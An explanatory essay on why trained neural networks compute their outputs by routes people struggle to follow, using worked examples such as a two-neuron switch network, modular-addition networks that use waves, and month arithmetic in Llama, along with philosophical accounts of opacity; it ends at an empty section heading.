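# Why goal-oriented systems can reach their outputs by processes people cannot follow

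## What a goal-oriented learning system is

A goal-oriented learning system is a computer system that gets its behaviour from training. An algorithm runs the system on many examples, scores the results against a numerical measure of success (the objective), and changes the system's internal numbers to improve the score. Chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest chess programs are all made this way. Their developers choose the objective and the examples and can inspect every internal number, but they often cannot explain how those numbers lead to a particular answer.

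In the Harvard Gazette's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers to call such a system a "glass box" rather than the usual "black box", because researchers can see all its numbers but do not yet know what they mean. Many companies keep their models' files private, though, so outsiders cannot see the numbers either.

### Written rules and trained numbers

Chess software shows the contrast between writing a program and training one. A chess engine needs an evaluation, a number for how good a position is. For decades, programmers wrote the formula for this number themselves. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described such a formula in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. It puts numerical weights on the pieces gained or lost, their mobility and other factors, and the program chooses the move with the greatest total. Anyone who reads the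 formula can explain why the program chose one move over another.

The free chess engine Stockfish kept a handcrafted evaluation until version 16.1, when its developers deleted it and relied entirely on neural networks. For Stockfish 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from another project, Leela Chess Zero. Developers still design much of the engine. For version 19 they added input features for pairs of pawns and removed redundant ones for threats, and the search through possible moves is still ordinary code. But nobody wrote the values of the network's parameters. The slogan that AI models are "grown, not built", which the blogger Scott Alexander repeats on Astral Codex Ten, is therefore accurate for the parameters but misleading about most of the rest of the engine.

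### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a long formula arranged in layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the result on. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. The number that a neuron computes for a particular input is its activation. Most networks also apply a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, which a single layer could compute.

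A staircase light with a switch at each end makes a small example. The lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up, and a programmer would write that as a one-line rule. A network can do the same job with two neurons. Let a and b stand for the switches, 1 for up and 0 for down:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
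| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network has eight parameters: four weights of 1 from the switches to the neurons, the constants 0 and −1, and the output weights 1 and −2. A person can still read what it does, since the first neuron counts the switches that are up and the second becomes active only when both are up. A person also picked the numbers. According to *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on this same function, nobody in 1969 had a broadly effective algorithm for finding such numbers automatically in a network with several layers.

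Gradient descent finds the weights by making small corrections. Suppose the last weight is −1.5 instead of −2. With both switches up, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 where it should be 0, so the squared error is 0.25. By calculus, the slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. The slope is positive, so lowering the weight lowers the error. Lowering the weight by one tenth of the slope brings it to −1.6, the output to 0.4 and the squared error to 0.16. Repeating this step on the same example moves the weight closer and closer to −2.

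The arithmetic above holds the other seven parameters fixed. Real training changes all the parameters together, each in proportion to its own slope. Backpropagation, described in the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks*, computes all these slopes efficiently. Even a teaching example in *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*, which uses three inputs and four neurons to tell dogs from cats, has 20 weights, and large language models can have trillions.

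### Language models and varied inputs

A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for each token that might come next. In pre-training, developers run it on billions or trillions of examples, and gradient descent raises the probability it gives to the token that came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

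Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check of whether mathematics or code is correct. Developers also train many current models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

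All these systems assimilate varied inputs, meaning they combine many kinds of evidence into shared internal numbers. Even in the staircase network, both switches feed both neurons, so every activation after the first layer depends on both switches. Raising switch a adds 1 to the output if b is down and subtracts 1 if b is up. Switch a's contribution can't be stated independently of b, because no separate path connects switch a to the lamp.

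A language model mixes its inputs much further. Components called attention heads let the computation at each token draw on numbers from earlier tokens. Evidence also suggests that quite different kinds of input end up in the same internal space. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that sentences with the same meaning in different languages produce similar activations in a model's middle layers. Altering the shared representation using one type of data changed the outputs for other types in predictable ways, so the model was using the overlap. The activations are not identical, and training could in principle set enough weights to zero to keep some input separate, but the objective does not reward separation for its own sake.

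### Three meanings of "goal-oriented"

People who call a system goal-oriented may mean that an objective selected its behaviour, which is a fact about its history. They may mean that it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, so the goal is a good guide to what it will do next. Or they may mean that something inside it represents the goal and steers its behaviour. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

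The classic as-if meaning grew out of wartime engineering, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, specifically work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admitted that this was vague and tightened it with the idea of negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining distance from the goal to correct its action as it goes. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition to reach, and neither does a gun, because it can be fired at random. They deliberately ignored internal structure and looked only at how outputs relate to inputs.

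A thermostat fits their account well. It turns the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough, and people readily speak of it as trying to keep the room warm. Whether the position of the dial represents a goal is debatable, but an electrician can explain the whole device, so purpose in the 1943 sense does not by itself make a system hard to follow. The thermostat's error signal changes the heating but never the rule that controls it, whereas in training the error changes the rule itself.

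Leela Chess Zero is a harder case. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the engine trains by playing games against itself, with a search procedure that uses the network to decide which moves to explore. Gradient descent then pushes the network's move preferences towards the moves the search visited most, and its prediction of the game's result towards the actual result. Training clearly selected this network according to an objective, and "it is trying to win" is a useful description of how it plays.

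It is less obvious what the network represents. Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied the network without the search. They trained a probe, a small separate model that makes predictions from the network's activations, to identify the best move two turns ahead, and it did so with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, depending heavily on the position. These results concern future moves, which are part of a plan, and having a plan is not quite the same as having a goal.

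The plan also does not always decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. The look-ahead worked normally in the failed puzzles, but the late layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7% of them. The training target would have put almost all its weight on the correct moves, so the fault was in the network, not the objective. A system selected by an objective does not necessarily check each step against that objective, or even act on the best answer it has computed.

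The third test case is a language-model agent, meaning a model plus software that lets it act in steps, often with tools. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, placed one in small mazes drawn as text. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal square, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Assuming that the agent is heading for the goal square predicts most of this behaviour, but not its moves towards the key. The researchers could also decode a rough map from the model's activations, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

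*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can represent a goal. The researchers looked for an internal state that forms before the action, allows different means of carrying it out, and lasts until the action is done. In a coding model they found 122 attention heads whose outputs encode the next sub-task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they moved that encoding into a program in another language, the model wrote the same operation in the new language up to 96% of the time from the best starting point. The model appears to repeatedly work out the goal by comparing the instructions with the code so far, rather than hold it in one continuous state. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that this counts as having a goal on some philosophical accounts, but not on those that require a single state to persist throughout.

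Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese, where random wandering is as consistent as any other behaviour with the hypothesis that the mouse seeks cheese. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal might be this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger, and its behaviour may not settle which. They raise the same problem of how specifically to describe the goal for tests of the system's internals. This seems a serious difficulty for as-if goals and represented goals, but it hardly affects selection by an objective, because the developers wrote the objective into the training code.

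Selection is also the only one of the three that the puzzle needs. A network that labels photographs "dog" or "cat" pursues nothing in any ordinary sense, and its developers may be just as unable to say how it arrives at "dog". (Selection is not enough by itself. The staircase network would stay readable if gradient descent had found those same eight numbers.)

### Turing and Wiener on learning machines

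Turing (1950) described the puzzle before it arose in practice. The essay introduced the imitation game, his conversational test for machine intelligence, and ended with a proposal to build a simple "child" program and educate it. The program would become less likely to repeat what led to punishment and more likely to repeat what led to reward. He added that the machine need not have feelings for this to work. Its teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and expected there to be very many satisfactory solutions.

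Earlier in the essay, Turing describes a different kind of ignorance. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones. Turing could have explained the program because he wrote it, but outsiders had only its replies. The teacher of a learning machine may be able to inspect the whole machine and still understand it no better than those outsiders understood Turing's program.

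Ten years later Wiener had working examples. Draughts programs could review the record of past games and adjust the weights in their own evaluation, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that such techniques take away the designer's effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He accepted that people might eventually understand the elements of any machine's behaviour, but worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished the job. Since people might not be able to intervene in time, he wanted them to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

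Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist known for his draughts program, disagreed in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. That is a fair reply about where the objective comes from, but it does not answer Wiener's point about the stages in between, because a programmer can specify a learning rule completely and still not know what the resulting weights do. The draughts programs Wiener described only adjusted the weights on factors that people had given them. A modern network also learns its intermediate factors, so anyone interpreting the weights must first find out which factors they apply to.

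## The difference between an input-output mapping and the route that computes it

A system's mapping pairs each input with its output, and its route is the sequence of internal steps that computes the output. Very different routes can produce the same mapping. A pocket calculator and an abacus both give 120 for 50 + 70, although the calculator switches transistors and the abacus needs a person to slide its beads. Someone could therefore know every output a system will give without knowing how it computes them.

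### What "not a simple mapping" can mean

A deterministic neural network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input. Mathematicians call any such pairing of inputs with outputs a mapping, however complicated it is. People sometimes object that a network is not just a mapping, but taken literally, this is false of any deterministic network. Chatbots are a partial exception because they usually choose each token at random, but the network still computes the probabilities for that choice deterministically.

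The objection makes more sense as the narrower claim that no short description made of parts with separate meanings covers the network's outputs. Simpler systems have descriptions that meet some or all of these conditions.

A lookup table lists every input beside its output. Each entry is easy to understand, but the table needs a separate row for every input, and a reader learns nothing about one entry from another. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table big enough to hold a conversation, but nobody could build one. A table of all 100-token inputs from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows.

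A linear score is a weighted sum, like the chess formula that Wiener described. It is short, and each weight can be understood on its own, as the amount that one more unit of its factor adds to the score whatever the other factors are. A decision tree reaches an answer through yes-or-no questions, so each path can be read as a rule. The whole tree can still be enormous, since one with 20 questions on every path has over a million endings.

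When the inputs are text or images, a deep network is far shorter than the table of inputs and outputs it replaces, but inspecting its parts does not reveal a separate meaning for each one. Even in the staircase network, the effect of one switch depended on the other. It is still hard to prove that people cannot follow a network's process, because a network that seems impossible to understand weight by weight may have a short description in other terms that nobody has found yet.

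There is also a trade-off between how short an explanation is and how much of a network's behavior it covers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained each one to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower limits on its accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, requires no understanding of the mechanism, and gives the true average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used the network's division into separate paths took about four million times fewer operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Relying on more of the researchers' account of the mechanism cut the number of operations by another factor of 16, but lowered the guarantee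 to 70.2%. The guarantee dropped because the weights contained small irregularities that the account did not explain, and a valid proof must allow for the worst way these could combine.

### Marr's levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. A calculator and an abacus can compute the same sum using different procedures and hardware. The input-output mapping belongs to the first level and the route mainly to the second, though a full account of the route would also include which physical parts carry out each step.

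For neural networks, "hardware" could mean the chip, but interpretability researchers more often use it to mean the neurons and weights, because the same network can run on different chips without any change in its route. A researcher can therefore know every weight (the third level) and have checked every answer (the first level) without knowing the route the network takes from input to output (the second level).

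### A network that learned to add modulo 113

This happened with a small network for modular addition. To add modulo 113, you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, much as hours wrap round at 12. For example, 50 + 70 is 120, which leaves 7. Inputs from 0 to 112 give 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and a programmer would handle them all with one line of code.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. It soon got every training pair right but most of the others wrong, as if it had stored a table. Then, around the 10,000th pass through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%,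 a late jump that researchers call "grokking". The dimensions in the paper imply more than 200,000 parameters, so even after learning to add, the network was much larger than the table of answers.

Inside, the researchers found waves. The network represents each number t by the cosine and sine of an angle, 2πkt/113, which amounts to placing it on a circle. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round that circle. To add two numbers, the network combines their cosines and sines according to two identities from school trigonometry:

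cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the right answer.

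Take 50 + 70 on the circle with frequency 14, and measure angles in steps of 1/113 of a turn. The number 50 sits at 14 × 50 = 700 steps, which is step 22 after dropping six full turns. In the same way, 70 sits at step 76. Together they make 98, and 14 × 7 is also 98, so 7 gets a full score. Unfortunately 15 sits at step 97, right next door, and scores 0.998. One circle leaves almost no margin for error, but the other four put the numbers in a different order and break the near tie. With equal weights for all five frequencies, the totals are:

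| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) By symmetry, 6 scores the same as 8. The next-highest scores after the right answer's 5 belong to 23 and 104, both at 2.59, rather than to its neighbours. The real network weights frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times as heavily as the others, but any positive weights would give the same answer, because the right answer scores highest on every circle.

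So a mapping that fits in one line of code can be computed by a route that hardly anyone would guess. The answers don't reveal the route either, because a machine that had stored all 12,769 of them would produce the same output.

### How researchers checked the mechanism

The first layer had significant strength at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This fit is stronger evidence because it needed only a few waves, whereas enough waves can fit almost any data.

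The stronger evidence came from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the network's error rose sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, so the computation described by the explanation performed better than the full network. When they removed only the ten components that carry the sines and cosines from what the neurons pass on to the output, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

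The mechanism also helps explain the sudden jump in accuracy. The researchers tracked the five frequencies through training and saw the wave procedure build up gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. Accuracy rose only when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The route had therefore been changing for thousands of passes before the mapping changed abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, identifies grokking as the controlled setting where this kind of tracking works most completely.

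*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an even wider gap between answers and internals. Researchers trained simpler networks on so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.40% of answers right. But the weights kept most of the wave structure, and when the researchers built an idealised network from that structure, it scored 95.8%. Some of that improvement must come from the idealising, so the result doesn't show that the failed networks contained a working adder. Still, anyone judging them by their answers would have concluded that they had learned nothing about addition.

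### Two procedures for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that small design changes could produce a different procedure. They called the procedure described above the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. In the other, the Pizza, the network instead averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it.

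An ordinary clock face shows how both the Clock and the Pizza can work. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Measured clockwise from the top of the dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3, which lies at 15° as seen from the centre, and doubles that angle to get 30°.

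The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock does not. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the halfway point is the centre of the dial, which has no direction at all. In the formula for the score, this appears as an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk divided by the modulus. In the earlier example, frequency 14 puts 50 and 70 on nearly opposite sides of the circle, 54 steps apart out of 113, so a Pizza network would get only about 7% of the full score from that circle.

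The researchers used the extra factor as a test, measuring how far the score for the right answer was independent of a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.85 for a standard transformer, as expected for the Clock, and 0.17 for one with its attention fixed at a constant value. When they kept only one circle in the second network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Other networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel or used arrangements that were not circular.

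One step remained unexplained in both papers. The researchers knew what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks, where the neurons have to double an angle. Each neuron receives a wave with its own starting point, or phase, and ReLU cuts off the negative half. Cutting off half of a wave adds a component at twice the frequency. The phases are spread almost evenly round the circle, so when the output weights combine the neurons, the doubled components reinforce each other and most of the rest cancels. In mathematical terms, the sum approximates the area under a curve with one thin rectangle per neuron:

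∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ is the phase and runs once round the circle. The formula predicts that each neuron's output phase should be twice its input phase, and in the trained network it almost exactly was. Yip and colleagues also found that Pizza networks look more like Clocks than they should. They have weaker circles at twice the main frequencies, and two numbers that are opposite on a main circle coincide on the doubled one, which makes up for the weakness.

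That finding blurs the boundary between the two procedures, and later work has tried to remove it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one abstract procedure. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the candidates to those near the right answer on one circle, and only the right answer fits every circle well. If this account is correct, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks closely matched that prediction.

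In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the first-layer neurons for a given frequency as one group. Across hundreds of trained networks, they found the disc shape of the Pizza in both supposed types, even in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

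McCracken and colleagues' evidence seems strong for the first layer, where the two designs should have differed most. Whether the whole procedures are "the same" depends partly on how finely one describes them, and Marr's second level does not specify how much detail to include. They give the example of two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. They count these as one algorithm, but someone who had to debug the programs might not. The distinction was still in use in November 2026, when *Grokking Can Be Steered*, by Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, checked which of the two procedures its networks used.

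The same study contains a much clearer case of one procedure carried out by different numbers of neurons. By changing the training rule, Sager and colleagues spread the same wave computation over either about 154 or about 254 of a layer's 256 neurons. Accuracy on unseen pairs was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6%. But the spread-out networks coped better when the researchers deleted neurons, and the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast when later trained on it. So two networks with nearly the same mapping and the same procedure can behave differently after damage or further training.

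Researchers have since worked out most of the remaining details for small networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain with proofs how noisy individual neurons in a two-layer network combine into a reliable answer, and show how each neuron ends up with a single frequency. Each neuron starts training with several frequencies, and the one whose random starting values were largest and best aligned comes to dominate. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier studies had not fully explained why training on these data produces waves.

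A strange route can therefore become intelligible after enough work. Every weight in this network was visible from the start, but nobody could understand the route until somebody found the right terms to describe it. That took several groups years of work, much of it by hand, even though the network was tiny and people already understood the mathematics of its task. This is some reason not to call a process incomprehensible just because nobody understands it yet, but it is weak evidence about how long it would take to understand a large model.

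### Addition inside language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of training on text, and similar waves appear in them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models on sums of numbers up to 99. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, which they examined most closely, attention heads bring the two numbers together, a group of middle layers builds the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. This process does not resemble carrying the one, the method given in one Anthropic model's description of its own addition.

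Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a Clock, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so the evidence for the name is incomplete. They also mention a rival reading by Nikankin and colleagues, who examined the same three models and concluded that the models use a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm.

Generalizing from the small networks could even mislead researchers about large ones. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 by ordinary base-10 addition, and then converting 14 into February. The model represents the months in a circle, so one might have expected it to move around that circle, as a Clock would. The circles it uses for the addition repeat every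 2, 5 and 10, which suits decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year.

To test this, the researchers copied part of the model's activations from one question into another. When they copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it answered 14. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. They fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one period.

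Other researchers are studying different parts of the process. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), for example, locates the point where the model starts writing out the result of a three-digit sum. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

But even a partial account of the route can explain mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong. October is month 10, so the correct total is 30. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from wrongly answered questions like this one into ordinary sums, the model produced the correct total in 63% of cases. In those cases it had added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month. No one could have learned from the wrong answers alone which of the two steps to fix.

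## What it means for a process to be unintelligible

A process is intelligible if someone can describe it in terms that let a person explain its outputs and predict them in new cases. It is opaque to an observer who cannot understand it in this way with the tools they have. For example, Llama's arithmetic is partly intelligible to Feucht and colleagues, who found the step that fails in "twenty months after October", but almost completely opaque to someone who only types questions into the model.

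Whether a process is unintelligible depends partly on the observer, which people easily forget. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers in explainable AI that treats opacity as an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems and a by-product of their complexity. Complexity does belong to the system. But the modular-addition network kept the same weights while researchers went from not understanding it to understanding most of it, so its opacity can't have been a fact about the network alone.

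### Humphreys's definition

Philosophers usually start from the definition that Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave for scientific computing. It has a weak and a strong form:

Opaque: agent X does not know, at time t, every relevant element of the process.

Essentially opaque: X's nature rules out ever knowing every relevant element.

Because the definition mentions an agent and a time, a process can be opaque to its users but not to its designer, or opaque this year but not next year. A lot also depends on which elements count as "relevant", which Humphreys leaves open. His example is a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to include. The word "every" makes the definition very strict, because a process is as opaque to someone who is missing one element as it is to someone who knows nothing. Humphreys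 mentions that one could define partial opacity, and San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* defends treating opacity as a matter of degree. That suits neural networks better, because researchers nearly always know something about how these networks work.

Humphreys believes that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque. His reason is that they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice, but what people can do in practice changes. He accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity would disappear. This is hard to reconcile with the strong definition, since new mathematics would not change human nature. A March 2026 post on the group blog Crooked Timber uses the more practical reading, in which people can't survey the steps in time to use the result, and can weigh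 the effort of surveying them against the benefit of the output.

Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is irrelevant, since even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow and a programmer can read the log afterwards. Length is an obstacle, because checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who did check every line might not see how the lines work together to produce the result. Humphreys could reply that the "relevant elements" include facts about how the steps combine. That would save the definition, but knowing all the elements would then be nearly the same as understanding the process.

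### Sources and kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell divides opacity according to the reason an observer lacks knowledge of the process. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists her three sources as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court order can end secrecy and a course can make up for a lack of training, but neither makes a billion weights easier to understand.

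Creel sets secrecy and lack of training aside, and asks what skilled people with full access might still not know. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

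People can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but found errors in the code only when they compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover that by reading the program. A person who has the weights of a small deep network can trace an image through every neuron to the final label and still not know what procedure the network has learned, which Creel counts as a lack of functional transparency.

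The philosopher Florian Boge separates the opacity of how a network learns from the opacity of what it has learned. A researcher could know the training algorithm perfectly without knowing which pattern in the data the network uses. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) makes a related distinction, calling a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they can't say how its parameters came from its training data. A doctor's explanation of a diagnosis can likewise refer to the case itself ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or to past cases ("earlier patients with your symptoms had cancer").

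Søgaard then asks which properties of deep networks cause each kind of opacity. He takes a model that people agree is transparent, adds one property, and considers whether the model becomes opaque. He starts with small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh the evidence from each feature separately.

| Property | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? | Søgaard's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
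| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No | Nobody can keep millions of nested rules in mind, but each number in a big naive Bayes model is still an easy statistic to compute |
| Continuity: values can vary smoothly | No | No | Small naive Bayes models use probabilities and are easy to follow |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Small decision trees are nonlinear, and so are simple tax systems |
| Instrumentality: internal parameters have no defined meaning | No | No | Combining inputs into one hidden quantity is no harder than using "mass" for volume times density |
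| Incrementality: learning from small batches in a certain order | No | Yes | Even in a network with two parameters, each value depends on a sequence of data that nobody stored |

The argument about instrumentality seems the weakest of these. Mass is easy to work with because people already have the concept and a name for it. A hidden quantity that matches no human concept could be hard to understand even if it combined only a few inputs. Søgaard replies that he found no small inference-opaque models in the literature, and he proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that none exist.

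### Different verdicts on one network

The modular-addition network shows where these accounts disagree.

On Creel's account, the network became functionally transparent when Nanda and colleagues found the waves, because people then knew which algorithm it was running. On Humphreys's account, it was strictly still opaque to Nanda and colleagues, because they did not know how the layer of neurons turned its inputs into its outputs. Whether that step was relevant depends on the question. Someone can explain why the network prefers 7 to 8 as the answer to 50 + 70 without knowing that step, but a complete account of the mechanism has to include it.

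Søgaard's verdict depends on what "inspect" means. If it means reading through the weights, the network is still inference-opaque, because an expert who does that today will learn no more than before. But if inspection includes months of experiments, the network's size was not enough to make it opaque, since a short description in terms of five waves covers most of what its more than 200,000 parameters do.

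Order-dependent training may be sufficient for training-opacity, as Søgaard argues, but the network also shows that it can't be the only cause. Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs at every step, so there were no batches whose order could be lost. Yet nobody could say at the time why the network had settled on those five frequencies. A later paper by He and colleagues traced the choice of frequency in similar networks to the neurons' random starting values.

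### Four conditions called "black box"

People use "black box" for at least four different situations, and they need different evidence.

**No access.** American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder cite it as a model that outsiders cannot inspect because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests that complexity is not the problem. A secret formula like this is opaque to the defendant by Humphreys's definition, but not to the company, and publishing it would remove the opacity. It is not opaque on Creel's account, because a skilled person with a copy could understand it.

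**Access without understanding.** This was the condition of the modular-addition network just after training, when its makers had every weight and no explanation.

People can understand parts of a process without understanding the whole. Researchers have identified 28 neurons that do addition in Llama, but they have no comparable account of the entire model.

**Impossibility for any human** is a much stronger claim than the others, and writers often make it when they have shown only one of the two conditions before it. From the outside, a process that nobody understands yet looks the same as one that nobody could ever understand.

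### What would show that nobody can understand a process

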